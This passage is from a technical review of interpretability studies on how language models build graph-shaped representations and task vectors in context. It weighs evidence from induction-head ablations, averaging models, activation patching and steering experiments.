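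These baselines rule out only perfect memorisation. A model that copies unreliably at first, and better as examples repeat, would also learn more slowly than either formula predicts. This could explain why the model's accuracy on honeycomb graphs was generally below both curves. Memorisation can also produce the two-phase shape. For a graph of 50 words, p₂ is 0.4% after 5 words of context, 26% after 50 and nearly 100% after 500, so on a logarithmic axis it is almost flat and then steep. Both formulas depend almost entirely on the ratio l/n, so memorisation also predicts that the rise comes later for larger graphs, in proportion to their size.

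Park and colleagues call the reorganisation sudden in their abstract, but in a figure caption they write that the model develops the representation continuously. The fitted break is a change in slope without a jump in accuracy, and logarithmic axes can produce false breaks. The results therefore support a gradual, accelerating change more than an abrupt one.

The new arrangement can also form alongside an old one. Language models represent the days of the week as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a shuffled order on a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The first two principal components kept the calendar ring, while the third and fourth held the new ring, and the energy fell along the third and fourth. The model's first predictions followed the calendar, but with enough examples it switched to the new order. The new task used directions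 with less variance, as when a network adds a weak shape direction to a strong colour direction, and CKA could easily miss this change.

### How an induction circuit traces a graph

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), a blog-track post at the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues that the model can do this task by copying. An induction circuit needs two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so if "bird" follows "apple", the hidden state at "bird" also records "apple". When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to positions that record "apple", such as the one at "bird", and raises the probability that "bird" is the next token.

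Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so this rule always produces a valid step, even without a map of the graph. If "apple" was followed by "bird" in one place and "house" in another, the circuit can divide the probability between them.

To find these heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B the same list of 32 random tokens twice in a row. A head scored highly as a previous-token head if it attended to the token just before the current one, and as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier copy. Arditi then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero and ran the model on 1,400-word walks over a grid of 16 words.

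| Heads removed | Accuracy, approximately | Grid in the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 | Remains |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

The random control makes this good evidence that the model relies on both kinds of head. However, without the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy was still about twice the 19% expected from guessing among the 16 words, and it kept rising as the prompt grew. The remaining accuracy may come from weaker induction heads or from another method. The experiment therefore doesn't establish Arditi's claim, in the conference abstract, that induction circuits can fully explain performance on the task.

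### How averaging neighbours can draw a map

Arditi also proposes that the grid in the hidden states is a by-product of the previous-token heads. These heads mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the state of a word then contains the word itself plus the average of its neighbours:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + (average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i).

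On the path A–B–C, suppose the three words start with unrelated hidden states a, b and c, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. All three states are equally far apart, so their distances don't reflect the path. Mixing gives a + b for A, b + (a + c)/2 for B and c + b for C. The new state of B is halfway between those of A and C, so the three states now lie on a straight line in the right order. The normalised energy falls from 4 to 2, the lowest possible value, although the calculation has no step that explicitly minimises it.

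The same thing happens on a larger graph. Arditi assigned random vectors of 4,096 numbers to the 16 words, mixed them once, and found a clear grid in the first two principal components. The model's hidden states also showed signs of mixing. When "math" followed "plane", the hidden state for "math" tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

A single round of mixing does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear. Arditi averaged over the last 200 tokens, in which each word occurs about 12 times however long the prompt is. A single round should therefore produce a grid about as clear after 200 tokens as after 1,400, but Arditi acknowledges that the grid emerges late. Real attention heads also transform the information they copy, which the simple model leaves out.

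Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller explanation. They assume that each layer splits its attention among four targets: earlier copies of the same word, its neighbours in the graph, all words equally, and the first token of the prompt. These patterns accounted for over 70% of the attention in trained models. Under this assumption, all the hidden states of one word approach a common value as the prompt grows, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the position. Each further layer averages over the neighbours again, which reduces the differences between adjacent words but leaves the gradual variation across the graph that produces the map.

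Yang and Tanaka also co-wrote the original study, which suggested that the model runs a process of energy minimisation. They now argue that the energy falls as a result of repeated averaging. This also explains why the energy never reaches zero, since the slow variation that survives averaging still has some energy. The proof assumes the attention patterns and shows how they produce the geometry. It doesn't explain why a trained model has those patterns or show whether later layers use the geometry.

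### Testing whether the model uses the map

Arditi's experiments leave that question open too. Accuracy fell when the induction heads were removed, even though the grid remained, so the grid alone is not enough for good performance. But the induction heads could read the grid, in which case removing them would also lower accuracy while leaving the grid in place. Removing the previous-token heads damages both the grid and the copying, so it cannot separate their contributions.

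Park and colleagues had tried a more direct test. They changed the first two principal components of the last word's hidden state to match those of another word, and checked whether the model then predicted the other word's neighbours. On the grid, the model's top prediction was one of those neighbours 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%.

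In an informal replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome removed the map instead. Deleting the three directions that best captured the grid across ten repeats lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads left accuracy at 28%, and deleting the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to guessing. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to performance.

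Both interventions show that the model uses information in these directions, but that information may be the identity of the word. An induction head needs the current word's identity to find earlier occurrences of it, and the directions that spread the words over a map also tell them apart. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "bird" could make the head look for earlier occurrences of "bird". Ransome's control is also too easy to pass, because three random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically contain less than 0.1% of the variance. A fairer control would remove three directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't follow the grid.

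### The case for two mechanisms

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) reply that copying local transitions and representing the whole graph happen in parallel. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When both graphs used the same 16 words and each supplied half the text, the grid was visible in some principal components of the hidden states and the ring in others. They argue that copying local transitions alone would produce a single blend of the two graphs.

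Finding the two graphs in different principal components does not show that the model separates them, because principal components are at right angles by construction. Averaging over both sets of neighbours might also leave traces of each graph in different components, and the mixing formula could be used to check this. Kowalyshyn and colleagues leave measuring the angles to later work. In a separate comparison on the ring, their normalised energy rose from 0.785 in short prompts to 0.828 in long ones, although by their definition a better match should lower it.

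They also found that the model needed more text to learn the grid than the ring, and more still as the ring's share of the prompt increased. They interpret this as a bias against complex graphs, since the grid has 24 edges and the ring 16. Copying would produce a similar result, because words on the grid have more neighbours to encounter and a larger share for the ring leaves less text about the grid.

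Their interventions are more informative. For activation patching, another name for transplanting activations, Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired grid prompts with ring prompts that ended in the same word, and copied the final hidden state from the grid run into the ring run at a chosen layer. They scored the result by the difference Δ between the model's average score for the word's grid neighbours and its average score for the word's ring neighbours:

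effect = (Δ_patched − Δ_ring) / (Δ_grid − Δ_ring).

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the model preferred the grid as strongly as it did after the grid prompt. The average effect over 200 pairs was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

The model has only 32 layers, so by layer 30 the final hidden state is almost the prediction itself. Patching it into another prompt transfers the answer, whichever mechanism produced it. To test whether the model was copying word pairs from the prompt, Kowalyshyn and colleagues looked separately at grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. The patch made the model favour these too from layer 26 onwards. But those pairs did occur in the grid prompt, which supplied the patched state. A walk of 1,400 steps crosses each of the grid's 24 edges about 58 times, so an induction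 circuit could already have found the neighbours before the patch.

Steering with an averaged vector avoids transferring one prompt's answer. The researchers averaged the final hidden state over 1,000 grid prompts and over 1,000 ring prompts, then subtracted the ring average from the grid average. Adding five times this vector in new ring prompts moved the model 45% of the way towards its preference after a grid prompt, and subtracting it moved the model the other way. A random vector of the same length had an effect of only 2%. A vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels had almost no effect, but it was probably very short because each average mixed both kinds of prompt.

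The steering result is fairly good evidence for a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt and influences predictions, but it does not show that the direction represents a graph. If the words kept their places from prompt to prompt, word frequency could explain part of the effect. A long walk on the grid spends a third of its time on the four central words, compared with a quarter for a walk on the ring. A vector that raises the probability of those words would also, on average, raise the probability of grid neighbours. Predictions for pairs that had not occurred in the prompt were much harder to steer.

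Copying is therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the performance, and averaging plausibly explains the map. It is still unclear whether the map contributes anything beyond the identity of the words. Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not remove attention heads in any of their experiments, so their results cannot show that a second mechanism survives without the induction circuit. The view that the map is a by-product also fits the earlier finding, in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, that models have trouble using such maps for other purposes.

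### Steps that never occurred in the prompt

A stronger test for a second mechanism uses prompts where copying exact pairs must fail. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, built a grid of 16 hidden nodes and gave each node four related words, such as four animals or four foods. The walk moved between nodes, but the prompt given to Gemma-2-27B contained only a randomly chosen word from each node visited. Some pairs of words from neighbouring nodes never occurred together in the prompt.

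After a long prompt, the model still scored the missing neighbours above words from unconnected nodes, though by a smaller margin than for pairs it had seen. A circuit that matches only exact words could not do this, but an induction head that also matches similar words could. If the prompt contains "dog" followed by "bread", such a head might predict a food after "cat". The model would need to group related words, which it can do from its original training, but not a map of the grid. Giving each node four unrelated words would test this explanation.

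In a simpler experiment on a grid of 36 words, Hosseini and colleagues tested the model on five-word walks and found that including the same walk earlier in the prompt made almost no difference. They take this as a sign that the model does more than copy. But a prompt of 1,024 words contains each step between neighbours about eight times in each direction, so one more copy of the steps in a walk should make little difference to an induction circuit either.

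### Different prompts, different changes

Hosseini and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether every kind of prompt reshapes hidden states in the same way. They measured how sharply the path of hidden states turns from token to token. If xₖ is the hidden state at token k and vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ is the step to the next one, the turn is

cₖ = arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖)).

The turn is 0 degrees when three successive states lie in order on a straight line, and 90 degrees when they form a right-angled corner. The average turn in the first layer minus the average in a later layer measures how much the model has straightened the path. Rotating or rescaling all the states together does not change the angles.

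The middle layers straightened the path much more on ordinary stories than on stories with their words shuffled. On the grids, longer prompts made the path straighter and lowered its effective dimension. Straightening and the model's scores for valid neighbours rose together across five prompt lengths, but this could be simply because both increase with prompt length.

Prompts made of worked examples gave a different result. In a task that asks for the capital of a country, each example has a question, some fixed formatting and an answer. As the number of examples grew, the path through the formatting straightened steadily. The path through the question became less straight after the first example and then changed little, while the path through the answer did not change significantly. On riddles, the path through the answer was less straight at the eighth example than at the first.

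The geometric change therefore depends on the kind of context, at least in this model and for this measure. The path seems to be straighter when the text continues a predictable sequence. It does not straighten in the answers, but the model may still have learned something there, because a hidden state can encode a task without changing how sharply the path turns.

### Task vectors and patching

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for hidden states that carry a task. They used a technique that Hendel, Geva and Globerson introduced in 2023 and applied it to three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The tasks included finding antonyms, translating words and picking a word from a list. The test has four steps:

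1. Give the model several worked examples followed by a new question, with the letters Q and A and a colon marking each question and answer.
2. Save the hidden state at the colon just before the missing answer, at one layer. This state is the task vector.
3. Give the model a different question with no examples, and overwrite the hidden state at the same colon and layer with the task vector.
4. Compare its accuracy with and without the replacement.

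The first step uses a dummy question unrelated to the one in the third, so the vector cannot contain the right answer. If the model now gives the antonym of a word it would otherwise have treated differently, the vector must specify which task to perform. For each task, Li and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on 50 questions and tested it on the remaining questions. Middle layers usually worked best.

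For 12 of the 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more examples restored more of the accuracy, roughly in step with the model's own improvement. The vectors also tended to vary less from prompt to prompt with more examples, though they varied more in some models from another family, Qwen3.

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, also found that the mechanism strengthens with more examples. In three model families, a circuit for learning abstract rules was detectable and already affected the output well before accuracy was high, much as a mechanism can be at work in grokking while accuracy is still low. Copying activations from prompts with more examples into a prompt with none raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, and copying them into a prompt with one example raised it from 17% to 88%.

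The two exceptions in the study by Li and colleagues were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models got better at these tasks with more examples, but even after 32 examples the task vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Transfer also failed on these tasks in Qwen3. Counting may require the model to keep a running result across several tokens or layers, which a single hidden state cannot set up. The vector may also contain the task in a form that does not work when inserted at one layer. The failure therefore shows a limit of this kind of transfer, but not that the models lack a representation of counting.

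### Readable everywhere, transferable in a few places

To learn when the model forms these vectors, Li and colleagues repeated the test with the other formatting tokens (the letter Q, the colon after it, the line break and the letter A). They copied each token's state into the matching token of a prompt without examples. For most tasks, this restored almost none of the accuracy, however many examples the original prompt contained.

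They also trained linear probes to identify which of the 14 tasks the model was doing. After the first full example, the probes were almost always right at every kind of formatting token. Differences in vocabulary make some tasks easier to tell apart, but accuracy stayed high for a set of tasks that share a vocabulary. Li and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a readable signal of the task throughout the prompt and forms a transferable version just before it answers.

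The test may account for part of this contrast, because the model produces its answer directly from the state at the last colon, while a state at an earlier token can affect the answer only if later tokens attend to it. Li and colleagues therefore also inserted states from other tokens at the last colon. The state from the colon after Q, which the model computes before reading the question, partly restored the task. Earlier tokens therefore also carry some transferable information, but less than the last colon.

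When a prompt required several different tasks in a row, such as an antonym and then a translation, inserting the vector from the colon usually restored only the first task. Transferable states for the later tasks formed at the commas between the answers, but inserting those states alone did not fully restore the later tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the complete instructions are spread over the colon and the commas, so replacing one hidden state at a time cannot recover them.
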